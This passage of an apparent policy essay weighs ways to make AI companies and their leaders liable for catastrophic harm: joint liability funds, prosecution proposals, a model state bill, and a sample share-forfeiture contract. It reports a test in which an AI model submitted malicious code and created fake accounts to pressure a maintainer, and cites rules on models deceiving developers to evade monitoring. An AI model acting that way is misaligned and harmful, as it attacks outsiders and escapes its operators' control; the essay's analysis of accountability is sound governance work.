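Friedman's proposal would make AI companies jointly liable for damages that the company at fault cannot pay. It is modeled on the funds US insurers use to cover the policyholders of a failed insurer. If a company with $50 billion caused $250 billion of harm, it would pay all it has, and the other companies would divide the remaining $200 billion according to how risky each one is. A company that owed 40% of the remainder would pay $80 billion, and a founder with 1.4% of its shares would lose about $1.1 billion because of a rival's mistake.

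This would give the founder a reason to care how rivals behave. Friedman expects the companies to watch one another, share safety techniques and perhaps set up a jointly owned insurer, as many large US law firms have done. The fund would also provide more money for victims, but a disaster on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, could exhaust the whole industry's resources.

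A company may take less care if others pay part of the bill. Friedman's main answer is to collect from the others only after the company at fault has run out of money, so that it has as much to lose as before. Friedman would allow exceptions, for example if the failing company were close to an important safety discovery, but these exceptions would weaken that answer.

Two other problems seem harder to solve. If the formula measures riskiness by computing power, number of parameters and revenue, as Friedman suggests, it rewards companies for being small rather than careful. Trout's fee for training runs could do the same. And if a rival has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a disaster each year, the founder's average annual loss is $1.1 million, which won't get much attention from someone with $20 billion. Rivals also can't inspect one another's laboratories. An insurer can demand inspections,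 which is an advantage of the scheme Trout prefers, a specialised insurer that covers only the catastrophes ordinary policies exclude and that the AI companies would ideally own jointly. Trout thinks lawmakers would have to require companies to join, and would bar any company from setting up an insurer just for itself.

### Proposals to make leaders personally liable

Recent proposals to hold AI leaders accountable focus more on lawsuits and prison than on pay. *On the Money* (Baker, 2026) argues that people who manage AI companies should face prosecution if they let dangerous models get out of control. Baker would prefer sensible regulation but doubts the current US government can supply it. *Giorgos Tsetis* (Tsetis, 2026) calls for personal legal consequences for executives who knowingly put the public at risk. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham,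 2026) reports on a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would create civil and criminal liability for developers and operators of AI agents involved in hacking.

Prison is a threat even to people who are too rich for any bond to matter or who do not work for money. But prosecutors would have to prove what an executive knew, often years later, so prison has the same weakness as other penalties that depend on tracing harm.

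The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make a developer liable for damages, regardless of fault, whenever its most capable models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a major failure of infrastructure. The bill also counts as a developer anyone who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training or release, but exempts passive investors and ordinary board members. This definition seems to include chief executives. However, the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the liability as falling only on companies, so a court would have to decide whether chief executives are covered.

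Even if chief executives were liable, their companies might pay on their behalf. The bill cancels contracts that make customers and other outsiders cover a developer's liability, but it does not clearly stop a developer from covering its own executives. According to Rijo, the contracts Anthropic published with its listing include one on indemnification, the usual name for such a promise.

### A sample contract

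The table sketches a contract that combines the more promising parts of these designs.

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| People covered | Founders, executives who can approve a training run or a release, and heads of research teams |
| Stake of founders and executives | Shares worth half of what they mean to keep, held by an independent custodian |
| Stake of team heads | Half of each year's share award |
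| Period | Five years, whether or not the person stays |
| Lose everything | Skipping a required safety test, refusing required outside evaluators, concealing a near miss, or harm on the scale in the institute's bill |
| Lose three-quarters | A reported near miss that followed a breach of the company's published safety rules |
| Lose nothing | A near miss despite following the rules, public criticism of the company, or a move to a rival |
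| Judge | Three outsiders who own no AI shares |
| Where the money goes | Victims or a public fund, never the company |
| Forbidden | Insurance, hedging, or reimbursement by anyone |

A founder who plans to keep $4 billion would pledge $2 billion and lose $1.5 billion of it after a reported near miss, more than the $1.3 billion needed to deter the early release. A team head who receives $1.5 million of shares a year would have $3.75 million at stake after five years. Losing three-quarters of that would deter a careless choice worth up to about $420,000.

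These figures depend on how often hidden near misses come to light. If outside evaluators working inside the company would discover 80% of them, hiding one costs the founder $1.6 billion on average, more than reporting it. If only 20% came to light, hiding one would cost $400 million on average. To keep reporting cheaper, the contract would then have to charge less than that for a reported near miss, so it would deter only choices that gained the founder up to about $60 million. Spending on evaluators' access may therefore do more than a larger bond.

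### Testing the contract on a real incident

The judges would need a definition of a near miss, and they could start with state law. California already requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and starting in January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. California's definition covers certain deaths and injuries, such as those a model causes after escaping control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

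In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, one of Anthropic's models submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute found that no harm resulted.

This would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived an outsider rather than its developer. A contract that used the state's definition would not cover one of the clearest warnings of the year. The contract would need a broader trigger, such as a model attacking people or systems without its operators' authorisation.

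With that trigger, the judges would have to decide who was responsible. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that a model's maker, its cloud host, the company that deploys it and the user may each bear part of the blame for what an AI agent does. In this case, the institute set up the test and Anthropic trained the model. The judges would ask whether Anthropic's executives knew of the tendency and whether they had followed their own rules. The executives would lose nothing if they had followed those rules.

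If they had not, a different problem would have appeared. Testing by the institute is voluntary, and executives who could lose $1.5 billion over what it finds would have a strong reason to stop sending it models. The contract should therefore exempt incidents in voluntary outside tests and penalize what the company does next. Executives would forfeit their shares if they released the model, or kept selling it, before an outside evaluator confirmed that the company had dealt with the fault. The institute later replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often, which is the kind of evidence the judges would want. This version would probably have cost nobody any money in July, but a careless release afterwards would have cost the executives their shares.

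### Who could impose it

A board can write such terms into new awards but cannot take back shares that people already own. At Anthropic, each Amodei sibling's 2026 stock units are worth about 1.2% of a founder's stake, so a founder could decline awards with unwelcome conditions and lose little. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect directors who favour the contract, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks it serves good governance more than AI safety. The founders would therefore have to agree to the contract, though placing shares with a custodian would cost them nothing unless a trigger occurred.

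Investors have more leverage before they hand over their money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and an investor who can demand revenue could also demand a safety bond. But revenue targets encourage growth rather than caution, and most investors want the same growth that the founders do. The likeliest exception is a large pension or index fund, which owns shares in thousands of companies and would lose money on the others if an AI disaster damaged the wider economy. Buyers of Anthropic's listed shares have less than half of the votes on most matters, so such a fund could ask for a safety bond but could not force the company to adopt one.

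Lawmakers can bind every company in their territory at once, so no company need fear that a domestic rival will offer easier terms. They can also borrow from banking legislation. Mondaq's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Re-Introduces Banker Clawback Legislation* describes a 2026 bill that would make US regulators recover up to three years' pay from executives of large failed banks. The trigger would have to change for AI companies, because they can do great harm without failing.

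States could also offer companies legal protection in return for adopting these pay designs. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters, provided that they had not acted recklessly and had published safety reports. A state could add an approved pay contract to the conditions, much as California does for its electricity companies. It would have to set the bond high enough to make up for the lawsuits it blocked, since executives who own shares lose less when their company is protected from lawsuits.

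No state or country can bind rivals abroad. The race Tan describes is mainly between the United States and China, and an American executive who believes a Chinese company will go ahead regardless can still prefer to go first and lose the bond.
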